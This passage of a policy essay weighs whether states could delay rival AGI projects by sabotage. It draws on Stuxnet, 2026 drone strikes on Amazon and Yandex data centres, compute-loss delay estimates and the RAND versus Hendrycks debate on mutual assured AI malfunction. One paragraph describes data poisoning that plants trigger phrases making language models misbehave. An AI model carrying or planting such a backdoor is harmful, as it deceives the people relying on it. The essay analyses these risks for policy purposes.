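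These counts treat developers as equals, but their chances of success differ. Suppose one rival firm has a 50% chance of success and four others have 5% each. There are still five firms, but attacking the leader now reduces the overall risk from 59.3% to 38.9%, for a net gain of 13.4. Having several developers protects a country from a single attack when their chances are similar.

An attacker also has to know which developer is ahead, and outsiders have been badly wrong about this. At the end of 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, all of the world's most advanced AI companies were American. A month later DeepSeek, a Chinese company most people had never heard of, released a model that rivalled the best American ones. A foreign government listing Chinese targets that December could easily have left it out. A developer that feared sabotage might also hide its progress. In the contest models that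 Chowdhury and Gürtler review, players sometimes avoid taking an early lead so that others won't turn on them later. OpenAI and Anthropic already hold back their strongest models for months, so even a well-informed rival may target a developer that is no longer ahead.

### Who holds the compute

Compute is more concentrated than one would expect from the number of developers. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Of these, only Google and Meta are also among the leading developers. As Epoch AI notes, their AI laboratories presumably run mostly on the parent company's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on other companies' data centres and reportedly want to invest in their own.

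The five owners each have many sites, so there are more than five targets. Renting also makes an attack harder to limit, because a strike on one cloud company's data centre could interrupt an AI developer, a bank and a hospital system at once. The victim's government might reasonably treat such a strike as an attack on the economy.

American developers would probably find replacement chips more easily than Chinese developers would. A large amount of the world's AI compute is not used by the top developers, according to Epoch AI. After an attack, the US government could press cloud companies to move some of it to the developer that had lost a site. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers may take a much larger share within a few years. If they did, less spare capacity would be available, and destroying a big data centre would do more lasting harm.

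Chinese developers have less compute and fewer separate sources of it. Europe 2031 puts China's current share of the world's AI compute at about 11%, measured by electrical power. That figure covers chips owned by Chinese companies, but many of the chips those companies use belong to others. 80,000 Hours notes that Tencent has a deal to rent advanced chips from Oracle. Bombing a data centre that held those chips would mean attacking an American company's property, and the US government can instead cut off Tencent's access with a letter from the Commerce Department.

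The November 2026 US rule on rented chips shows how far Chinese companies depend on the same suppliers. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives, according to Business Standard's *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to Chinese chipmakers*. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and may move up to half of its Nvidia hardware budget. The rule has also disrupted Z.ai and Moonshot. It has therefore affected at least five of China's leading developers, which an attack on any one company could not have done.

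As these companies leave Nvidia, they are turning to several chip designers, but they may come to share a different weak point in manufacturing. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on chips from its own design unit, T-Head. ByteDance is developing its own chips and also buys from Huawei and Cambricon. Among domestic suppliers, Tencent buys mainly from Huawei, and it also backs another chip designer, Enflame. Business Standard reports that TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers, and that the new American rules also make it harder for them to use Samsung. Much of this work will probably go to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which cannot expand freely.

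An American government can use regulation to cut off rented Nvidia chips and restrict SMIC's supply of foreign machines, but it cannot order an established factory in Shanghai to stop work. If Chinese AI came to depend mainly on SMIC, Washington would lose its easiest way of slowing every Chinese developer at once, and SMIC would be the obvious target for sabotage if a government were still determined to slow them all.

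### If a country merged its developers

Some proposals would combine a country's developers into one national project, or the West's into one Western project. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad overall. Forethought tentatively guesses that it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate too much power in one organisation.

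A merger would also give a foreign attacker a better target. If the five firms in the worked example became one project with the same 67.2% chance of success, an attack that halved this chance would be worth 33.6 and cost 7, a net gain of 26.6. Before the merger, the attacker could gain at most 4.6 from sabotage, and only if it attacked all five firms and was penalized just once. The merged project's chance of success would probably be lower than 67.2%, because it would try fewer approaches, but it would remain the better target unless that chance fell below about 23%.

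Better security could change that. A merged project would have one body of software to protect instead of five, and the government could give it the best guards and engineers in the country. If an attack then cut the project's chance of success by less than about a tenth, the attacker would be worse off for trying. But such an important project would also attract more determined attacks, which might begin before the defences were ready.

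How much the merger helps a saboteur depends largely on what it combines. If a government put every researcher under one director but still trained models at a dozen sites with separate power supplies, the computing equipment would be no easier to damage than before, although a spy who corrupted the shared software might reach every site. Separate companies that all rent from one large campus already offer a physical attacker a single target.

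China has a stronger technical reason than the United States to merge its developers, because they share a much smaller supply of chips. If the best-supplied Chinese developer has a third of their combined compute, a merger could triple its supply. On the Institute for Progress's figures, that would be worth about five months of progress, which would close most of the present gap with the United States. However, the one-third share is a guess. The full gain is also unlikely, because the companies need many of their chips to serve customers, and because the chips come from several designers and are spread across several countries, which makes them hard to use together.

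Beijing has not publicly ordered such a merger. It has set up a state-owned company, China National Data Group, to pool data from different industries and regions, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. The pooled data may help Chinese developers train their models, but the developers remain separate, and a saboteur could do little damage to the data because it is easy to copy.

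Sabotage might cause a merger. In his IAPS essay, Delaney acknowledges that independent companies make many of the key decisions in the United States, but he expects Washington to take a more active role if China starts attacking them. After a serious attack, the government might move the surviving developers' most important work to a few protected sites. China would then have fewer targets to find, but each would be more valuable and harder to reach.

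## What attacks on AI projects cost and how much delay they buy

The worked example assumed that an attack is cheap to carry out and halves a firm's chance of building AGI. There is no public record of a government attacking a frontier developer, so nobody can check those assumptions directly. The closest evidence comes from the sabotage of an Iranian uranium plant and from drone strikes on commercial data centres in 2026.

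### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the usual precedent for covert sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues liken it to hackers secretly degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The malware infected equipment that controlled centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Centrifuges spin uranium gas very fast to separate out the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Stuxnet made some of them run at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The American and Israeli governments have never officially claimed the operation. But the journalist David Sanger, who interviewed officials involved in it, reported in The New York Times in 2012 that the two countries had run it jointly, in a programme that began in 2006.

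The security company Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers might have needed about six months to write the malware, or at most five person-years of work. The rest of the operation probably cost far more, though no total is public. Sanger reported that the Americans built replicas of the Iranian equipment and tested the malware on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered. The attackers also needed detailed intelligence about the plant and a way to get the malware into its controls, which were not connected to the internet.

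Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, according to David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studies inspectors' reports. They inferred that Stuxnet was the likely cause, which is reasonable but not certain, since centrifuges of this model often broke without sabotage.

Experts still disagree about how much Stuxnet delayed Iran. Obama administration officials told Sanger that the sabotage programme had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Albright and colleagues concluded in 2011 that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium. Ivanka Barzashka found in a 2013 RUSI Journal article that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the period of the supposed attacks, and argued that Stuxnet may have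 helped Iran on balance by making it more careful about security.

Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. Iran's monthly uranium production could have risen after the attack and still been lower than it would have been without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, and officials who approved a secret operation have a reason to believe it worked. The best-known act of covert sabotage took several years to prepare and delayed Iran by somewhere between zero and two years.

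### From centrifuges to chips

An attacker would need similar preparation against an AI developer, and the results might not last as long. Iran ran the same model of centrifuge for years, which gave the attackers time to study it. Frontier developers change their chips and software often, so a method that took three years to prepare could be useless by the time it was ready. But a company with thousands of employees and an online business is probably easier to get into than Natanz was.

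The biggest difference is that an AI developer can restore a deleted model or an interrupted training run from backups and may lose only hours of work.

Secret corruption could cost more, because the developer keeps paying for training that it will have to throw away. Suppose saboteurs corrupt a training run for four weeks before engineers notice, and the engineers then spend two weeks finding the cause. The developer loses six weeks. If they had noticed within a day, it would have lost little more than two. The damage would be greater if nobody could tell which saved versions of the model were sound, or if the model was merely mediocre and the developer blamed its own methods.

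AI chips would be harder to replace than Iran's centrifuges. Iran could build more centrifuges, and it replaced the lost ones within months. Export controls would make it hard for a Chinese developer to replace lost Nvidia chips, and even an American developer would have to join a long queue or persuade another customer to give up its place. An attack that destroys chips should therefore cause a longer delay than one that only damages files.

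### The delay from lost compute

The Institute for Progress's figures imply that a developer with half as much compute falls about three and a quarter months behind. If an attack destroys a share *f* of a developer's compute and nobody replaces it, a rough estimate of the delay in months is therefore about 3.25 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *f*)).

| Share of compute destroyed | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 weeks |
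| 25% | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 3¼ months |
| 75% | 6½ months |
| 90% | 11 months |

Small attacks achieve very little by this measure. An attack that destroyed the same share of a developer's chips as Stuxnet apparently did of Iran's centrifuges would delay the developer by a little over two weeks. Delaney's prediction about Chinese sabotage requires a delay of at least six months, which would mean destroying about 72% of a developer's compute. Because there are several leading American developers, the attacker would have to do this to all of them.

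These estimates are averages, and a real attack could do more or less harm. A sudden loss interrupts work in progress and leaves engineers dealing with the damage instead of improving models. But a developer could shorten the delay by renting replacements or copying a competitor's model.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS said that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that one landing nearby damaged a third site, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). According to The Stack, a technology news site, this was probably the first physical attack on a data centre owned by one of the largest cloud companies.

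The explosions damaged buildings and interrupted power, and water used to fight the fires ruined more equipment. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reports that banking apps and corporate services in the region stopped working. More than six months later, the damaged facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline.

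AWS groups its data centres into "availability zones" so that customers can keep running if one zone fails. In Bahrain, damage across several zones exceeded what this system was designed to withstand. After the first zone was damaged in March, AWS started advising customers there to leave, and most had left before trouble at a second zone made the whole region unavailable in April. In September, Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS could not restore anything held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies.

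Customers therefore saved a lot of data in the weeks between the first damage and the second, though those with no copy elsewhere lost theirs. To destroy data permanently, an attacker would have had to hit every zone before customers could move their data, which takes more weapons and planning than hitting one building.

Threats may also have slowed construction. Iran threatened to destroy a planned $30 billion data centre near Abu Dhabi, part of the Stargate project in which OpenAI was to be the first tenant. It never carried out the threat, but by September OpenAI still had not signed a lease. The UAE was reportedly reviewing the wider project, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The war is a likely reason for the hesitation, though large property deals stall for many reasons. OpenAI can also rent elsewhere,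 so a delay in Abu Dhabi wouldn't necessarily delay its models by as much.

### The strikes on Yandex

Ukraine came closer to attacking an AI programme in October 2026, when its drones hit three of the six Russian data centres of Yandex, Russia's best-known internet company, between 8 and 11 October. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that two of them shut down completely. Drones also hit sites belonging to Sber, Russia's largest bank, and the social network VK that month. Russia had spent the previous month attacking Ukrainian data centres and telecoms equipment, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine responded "in mirror-like fashion".

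Two of the Yandex sites housed the company's three supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) summarised an investigation by the Russian-language outlet T-invariant, which found that the sites' cooling systems used outside air and had drawn soot into the servers. T-invariant's early estimate was that cleaning the servers could take up to half a year and that replacing damaged Nvidia A100 chips under sanctions would take years.

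On 26 October, however, Yandex said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The company had a reason to play down the damage, and its statement is the only public evidence that the machines survived. It also mentioned bringing them back online, so they were evidently still off more than two weeks after the first strike. If Yandex was telling the truth, its AI programme lost weeks or months of computing to the attacks, rather than the years T-invariant feared.

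Yandex's ordinary services recovered fairly quickly. By the end of October the company had restored the main functions of all of them. It also restored access to 99.99% of the files on Disk, its file-storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). In November Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reported that 2.84% of the customer data in Yandex's cloud was permanently lost, because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform.

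The attacks also did much harm outside the company. They disrupted payments, navigation and ride-hailing in Russia, and the strike on Vladimir damaged substations and cut power to parts of the city. Ukraine was already at war with Russia and may have welcomed this wider harm, but a government that wanted only to delay a rival's AI would find it harder to present such an attack as limited.

### Why a leading programme would be harder to stop

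Both sets of strikes show that cheap weapons can disable expensive buildings. Russia claimed to have shot down 479 Ukrainian drones on the night of the Vladimir attack. At an assumed $100,000 each, those drones cost about $48 million in total, and most were presumably aimed at other targets. An AI data centre costs at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity, so a successful attack on a large one could do damage worth hundreds of times the cost of the attack.

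But neither Iran nor Ukraine attacked a leading AI programme. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the Yandex strikes are likely to have minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia may be three to five years behind the United States and China. Yandex's three supercomputers are also small by current standards. Their combined peak speed is about 70 petaflops, according to figures in TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. That is around 3,600 A100 chips, judging by the A100's rated speed, and they would do roughly the AI work of 1,200 H100s. Project Rainier, the Indiana data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic, has nearly 400 times as much computing power, with the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

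A site as large as Project Rainier is easier to find and more valuable to hit, but it is much farther from America's rivals than the Amazon sites in the Gulf, which are within 200 miles of Iran. To attack it, China would need long-range weapons or agents inside the United States. An American strike on a data centre in China would have to get past the air defences of a nuclear power. Iran and Ukraine were each already at war, so attacking one more kind of target added little to the danger they faced. A government at peace would risk starting a war, and that risk could easily outweigh everything it spent on the attack.

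The quick recovery of most Amazon customers is weak evidence that an AI developer would recover as quickly. A bank can move its records to another region and rent a few servers there. A developer that lost Project Rainier would keep its current model but struggle to train the next one, because it would need hundreds of thousands of chips connected closely enough to train a single model. The American government might help it take some from other customers, but that would require negotiation, new wiring and probably months of work.

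A campaign to stop American AI would therefore be very different from the 2026 strikes. It would have to destroy most of several companies' compute, at sites across a large country, and then prevent them from rebuilding.

### A model of degrading a rival's capacity

In *AI Sovereignty* (2026), Timothy Clancy of the University of Maryland and Asmeret Naugle of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories set out which parts of an AI programme a rival might attack. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects, without numbers. It combines cabinets of AI servers into data centres, and data centres into a country's total computing power. The country's strength in AI depends on that total and on how many frontier models it has.

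Growth requires chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. When a country needs more of one of these than it has, it invests, and the new supply arrives after a delay. The delay differs by input, so a country can have plenty of chips but too little electricity to use them. Growth is rapid at first and levels off when some input runs short. The model treats both countries the same way. Each can increase its own inputs or reduce its rival's by means such as physical attack, hacking, economic pressure and propaganda that encourages local opposition to data centres.

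Under the model, an attacker should consider both which input is scarce and how long each input takes to replace. Suppose a country has enough chips for 100 units of computing but enough electricity for only 80. Destroying 15 units of chips achieves nothing, because the remaining 85 are still more than the country can power. Cutting off 15 units of electricity reduces its computing to 65, but if engineers restore the power in two months, the country loses only 30 unit-months of computing. Destroying 30 units of chips reduces its computing by less, to 70, but if new chips take a year to arrive, the country loses 120 unit-months.

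The Vladimir strike fits this pattern. The regional governor said crews had restored about 80% of the electricity in the affected areas by that same morning, while the data centre remained shut. Power supplies are attractive targets because they are exposed, but an attacker may have to keep hitting them.

Clancy and Naugle's model cannot be used to estimate how long an attack would delay an AI project. They give no estimates of damage or repair times and plan a numerical simulation for later. They also leave out tampering with chip supplies, better chipmaking machines and more efficient training. Training efficiency matters a great deal for sabotage, because a developer that learns to train the same AI model with half the computation can lose half its chips and still finish.

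Data poisoning, the deliberate contamination of training data, is missing too. Help Net Security calls it a low-cost method of sabotage, because a 2025 study by Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as the training set grows. The study is poor evidence that poisoning would delay a rival, though its finding is worrying for anyone who relies on the model. It mainly tested whether a trigger phrase would make a model misbehave, and a model with that flaw can still be just as capable at everything else.

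### The argument that mutual sabotage would fail

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney accept for the sake of argument that AI could bring world domination, but doubt that sabotage would prevent it. They point out that a country can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training to another one, and might also spread the training across many sites or put it underground. The threat of sabotage is also less likely to deter than the threat of nuclear retaliation, because a nuclear-armed state can be almost certain of devastating its attacker, while a saboteur cannot be nearly so certain of stopping an AI project.

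They also argue that the victim could deter sabotage. The United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a very damaging cyberattack, so China would have to weigh that risk before attacking an American data centre by hacking or with missiles. AI also improves gradually, with no moment as obvious as a missile launch, so a government could keep putting off an attack until it was too late.

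Theft might serve a trailing country better than sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model. Stealing one would narrow the gap between the countries without destroying anything, whereas sabotage would not improve China's own models.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats of sabotage can be useful even if they don't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, other countries would have clearer evidence of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also think deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but no country has taken down the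 American power grid.

This example supports Wildeford and Delaney at least as much as it supports Hendrycks and Khoja. If a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid, it might also deter China from sabotaging an American data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja need American threats to be strong enough to show that vague deterrence works, but too weak to deter attacks on AI projects.

The two sides also disagree about how much delay is enough. Wildeford and Delaney stress that the victim can recover, while Hendrycks and Khoja care most about an intelligence recursion. If AI systems were then doing research ten times as fast, a three-month interruption would set the victim back two and a half years at the old pace, so even a temporary attack could be worthwhile. But China is about seven months behind, so it would need a longer interruption than that just to catch up, unless it was also speeding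 up or had stolen the American work. It would also have to strike in time. Some critics think a recursion could be over within weeks, though Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

Repeated attacks could add up to a long delay only if they kept working. Suppose the first attempt has an 80% chance of causing a three-month delay. If later attempts are just as likely to succeed, ten attempts cause an expected delay of 24 months. If the victim learns from each attempt and halves the next one's chance of success, the expected total never exceeds 4.8 months, even with unlimited attempts. Some learning seems likely, since Amazon's and Yandex's customers have already moved data and changed their backups after a single round of strikes, but learning to protect a building from missiles is far harder than learning to back up files.

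### Hardening, dispersal and underground sites

A developer can make its data centres harder to damage with thicker walls, drone jammers and air defences. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says these measures are available but costly, and may not stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones. They also don't protect a power station several miles away, so an attacker who cannot damage the data centre itself may still be able to cut off its electricity.

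Officials in the UAE have suggested building data centres underground, which would protect them better from drones. But the servers would still need power lines and cooling. A rack of AI servers uses between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and Project Rainier draws about 751 megawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Hendrycks and Khoja think this makes frontier data centres very hard to bury, while Wildeford and Delaney think a sufficiently motivated military project might manage it. Both views could be right if an underground site were possible but took so long to build that its owner fell behind.

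Protection slows a developer even if nobody attacks. If security adds 20% to the cost of computing and the budget is fixed, the developer can afford only 83% as much compute. By the formula used for destroyed chips, that delays it by nearly four weeks. If building underground doubled the cost of computing, the delay would exceed three months, the same as if an attacker had destroyed half its chips. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a heavily protected project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and add that its owner would struggle to adapt the site if the project later needed ten times as many chips.

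This is the best argument that threats of sabotage would have some effect. A rival could delay a cautious developer by weeks or months without attacking. But the threat would have to be believable enough to change the developer's plans, and so far American companies have mostly kept building enormous sites above ground.

Dispersing compute can reduce the damage from any one attack. If a developer divides its compute equally among ten sites, losing one delays it by about two weeks. An attacker would have to destroy eight sites to delay it by more than six months, which would take an average of 16 attempts if half failed. Yandex said after the strikes that it was moving to a more distributed system, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026).

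Training one model across distant sites is slower because the chips must constantly exchange results. If this wasted 10% of the developer's compute, dispersal would delay it by about two weeks, the same as losing one of the ten sites. Dispersal would be worthwhile for a developer that expects several attacks, but not for one that expects none. Ten sites also need ten power connections, and most older data centres would have to be rebuilt to provide the liquid cooling that any rack above 100 kilowatts needs.

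Backups are by far the cheapest protection. After the October strikes, Yandex turned on backups by default for new virtual machines in its cloud. A frontier developer can store extra copies of its weights for a tiny fraction of what spare chips would cost. But each copy gives a spy another chance to steal the model, so a developer that fears theft more than sabotage may prefer to keep very few.

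## How the rival state would respond to sabotage or to subsidy

Backups and spare chips determine how quickly a developer recovers from an attack, but its government decides how to respond. It might give in, attack the other country's data centres, go to war or move the developer's work to secret state-run sites. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that the response will depend largely on how destructive the attack was and how clearly the victim can trace it.

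### Backing down

Delaney's essay for IAPS gives a 60% chance that Washington would back down after serious Chinese attacks. Delaney thinks the American public cares little about gaining a decisive strategic advantage but would care a great deal about avoiding a nuclear war. A settlement that left both countries as great powers could still satisfy most American aims. China would probably have to limit its own AI in return, because Washington would be much more likely to escalate if China attacked American developers while speeding up its own AI development. A president could accept such a deal without admitting to yielding, since the White House could say it was slowing down for safety reasons.

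Delaney also gives reasons to expect defiance. Officials may think that giving in looks weak, or may want dominance enough to risk a war. They may not believe Chinese threats, because many of China's past "final warnings" were followed by little action. They may also hope to continue training models underground or at widely scattered sites.

Secrecy would make sabotage safer for China but an American retreat less likely. If Beijing denies everything, it cannot say what would end the attacks or offer anything in exchange. To bargain, it would have to admit responsibility in private while both governments kept quiet in public. Public silence helped in 2007, when Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that Syria was secretly building. Israel did not acknowledge the strike until 2018, and Syria, which denied having a reactor, cleared the site and did not retaliate. But few people had known about the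 reactor, whereas millions of customers would notice the loss of a large American data centre.

A nuclear-armed country has also made some concessions under the threat of attack. In 1969, after border fighting between the Soviet Union and China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union struck China's nuclear sites. China, which had tested its first bomb only five years earlier, put its forces on alert but also agreed to border talks that autumn. The Soviet Union never attacked, so both governments may have been backing away from a war.

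If the victim backs down, the attacker gets the delay it wanted and avoids a war. The delay is especially valuable to a country that is behind in AI, because a slowdown on both sides keeps the leader's advantage from growing. Backing down also gives the attacker a reason to try the same thing in the next dispute. A government that foresaw this might publicly promise to retaliate. Mueller notes that a public promise makes a threat more believable, because leaders suffer politically for breaking it, but that a precise promise also shows a rival how far it can safely go.

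### Retaliating in kind

A victim that won't yield but doesn't want a war may attack the other country's computers in return. American officials blamed Iran for malware that wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, and for attacks that repeatedly made American banks' websites unavailable. Many analysts saw both as revenge for Stuxnet. Like Stuxnet, both were cyberattacks, but they hit easier targets. Ukraine chose a more similar target when it struck Russian data centres after Russia had attacked Ukrainian ones.

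A country that is losing the AI race might welcome such an exchange. Mueller compares it to giving up a rook in chess to take the opponent's queen. The comparison works only if the trailing country can do more damage than it suffers. If each country destroyed half of the other's compute, the United States would still have 16 times as much compute as China, and each would be set back by about three and a quarter months. If China destroyed 75% of American compute and lost 50% of its own, it would narrow the gap by three and a quarter months, or nearly half of the current American lead.

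The United States, which is ahead, would then probably rebuild faster, because its companies can replace lost chips more easily than Chinese companies can. An exchange of attacks could therefore help China at first and the United States later. A government that expected AGI within months might care only about the early effect.

The victim also has to know whom to punish. James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a military that fears hacking cannot easily tell an enemy's work from its own mistakes. An AI developer would have the same difficulty. If a programming error caused a training run to fail during a crisis, officials might blame a rival and retaliate for an attack that never happened. Fearon also sees a benefit in this uncertainty, because a government that doesn't trust its own systems may hesitate to start a war.

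Mueller doubts that the threat of a matching attack would deter a trailing rival. The leader would probably have to threaten greater harm, but the rival might not believe the threat, since carrying it out could start a much larger conflict.

### Why hacking and bombing are different

States tolerate a good deal of hacking. IAPS describes cyberattacks as normal in international affairs, but strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects as far outside current norms. In 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world and disrupted large American companies. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The United States responded with sanctions and criminal charges and did not use force.

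A country that sabotaged a frontier AI developer could not count on the restraint that states have shown after past cyberattacks. Most of the hacking that states tolerate is spying, and NotPetya's American victims were not its main target. If China deliberately ruined a training run that had cost billions of dollars, the United States would have little precedent for its response.

A state that wants to stay anonymous has limited options. Mueller thinks the United States would know who did it if anyone bombed American AI sites from the air. Hackers and agents might escape blame, but he notes that attacks small enough to hide may have smaller effects. A six-month delay would require destroying nearly three-quarters of a developer's compute, which nobody could pass off as a series of accidents. Corrupting a training run would be easier to hide.

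A missile strike on a nuclear power's territory would be far more dangerous, but it would not inevitably lead to nuclear war. In May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir. Pakistan struck back, and each country attacked the other's air bases before they agreed to a ceasefire after four days. Neither used nuclear weapons. But India and Pakistan had fought several times before, and the United States and China have no comparable experience of exchanging missiles and stopping.

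### Military escalation and RAND's warning

In March 2025 three RAND researchers criticised the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), arguing that a standing threat of sabotage could start the war that MAIM's supporters hope to prevent. Mazarr restates the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

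RAND's researchers expect the threat of attack to fail as a deterrent. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so neither has much reason to believe the other would try. A country that stopped its AI programme to avoid an attack would lose about as much as if the attack had succeeded. A developer close to superintelligence would have a reason to hurry, since its country could block an attack once the developer had succeeded.

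The threat could still make both governments more likely to fight. AI progress has no obvious point at which a project becomes intolerable, and intelligence about a secret project is rarely good enough to justify a war. Each government would therefore watch the other with what the commentary calls "an intensity verging on paranoia", and might attack because of a misunderstanding. The commentary calls the result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Its concern is more with deliberate decisions made on bad information than with accidents. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident.

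Leaders who expect to lose everything might knowingly accept a high risk of war. Suppose Beijing thinks that a ruinous war with the United States would be as bad as losing all its power. If it sees a 50% chance that an American superintelligence will leave it powerless, and an attack would reduce this to 20%, attacking is the better choice if the chance of starting the war is below 37.5%. If it sees only a 10% chance, and an attack would reduce this to 4%, the limit falls to about 6%. Mueller compares China's possible desperation to that of Japan in 1941, whose leaders began a disastrous war because they thought the alternative was worse.

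Hendrycks and Khoja reply that RAND is blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. If governments cannot see each other's progress clearly, and a breakthrough could come at any time, they may attack too early whether or not anyone has proposed a doctrine. They argue that an agreed escalation ladder and inspections would make such mistakes less likely. A threat aimed only at fully autonomous AI research might also push a rival towards less dangerous methods.

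They also reject RAND's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive". In their view, a country that seeks total dominance through superintelligence is the aggressor, and a rival that disables its project is defending itself. They expect international norms to change as governments understand the danger. Mueller notes, however, that attacking just before an enemy does may be legal, while attacking to stop a more distant threat usually is not. A training run that might produce a dangerous model next year would be weak grounds for claiming self-defence. The victim's government would probably see the attack as aggression whatever lawyers elsewhere concluded.

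The disagreement depends on what governments would do without the doctrine. If they would attack each other's projects anyway, agreed rules could prevent some of the worst mistakes. Otherwise, a doctrine of sabotage could give them the idea and a reason to prepare. Mazarr's evidence favours RAND for now. He says neither country seems to be considering a pre-emptive attack, even though both are investing rapidly in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that attitudes will change when fully autonomous AI research begins, and no current evidence rules that out.

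RAND's researchers prefer to make attacks less attractive without threatening any. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and make their own programmes harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend a more resilient AI industry as an alternative to an all-out race. Spare data centres would not make an American developer more able to attack China. But the same precautions would protect an American bid for dominance, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to stay vulnerable.

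Military escalation would probably favour neither country. The United States has many more nuclear warheads than China, but Fearon argues that a country with well-protected nuclear forces can resist almost any threat on a matter it considers important enough. He expects this to remain true after AGI. If leaders in Beijing and Washington agreed with him, they would fear each other's AI less and have less reason to attack it.

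### Continuing in secret

An attack can also persuade a government to take over work it had left to companies, or to step up work it had pursued half-heartedly. The usual example is Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that Israel bombed on 7 June 1981, before it started operating. Israel said Iraq intended to use it to make plutonium for bombs. The strike's defenders point out that Iraq never got a working replacement and still had no nuclear weapon when an American-led coalition attacked it in 1991.

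Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of Iraq's nuclear programme, disputed this success story in a 2011 article in International Security. She argued that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without committing to it, and that French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to divert plutonium from Osirak. After the strike, Saddam Hussein's government began a secret programme to enrich uranium instead. The political scientist Dan Reiter has cited figures showing that Iraq's nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

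Braut-Hegghammer accepts that enrichment was a slower and more difficult route to a bomb, but thinks Iraq was close to being able to build one a decade after Israel's 1981 strike. The strike may therefore have delayed Iraq's first possible bomb and made Iraq much more determined to get one. Nobody can know what Saddam would have done without the strike, since he was already at war with Iran and had other reasons to want nuclear weapons. But the strike did not end Iraq's programme, which continued until the 1991 war and the inspections that followed.

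An attack on China's AI companies might persuade Beijing to start a centralised AGI project, which it shows no sign of pursuing now. The government could move the best engineers and chips to military sites and stop companies from publishing their models. American developers would lose little, since they are ahead, but American officials would learn much less about what China was building.

### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

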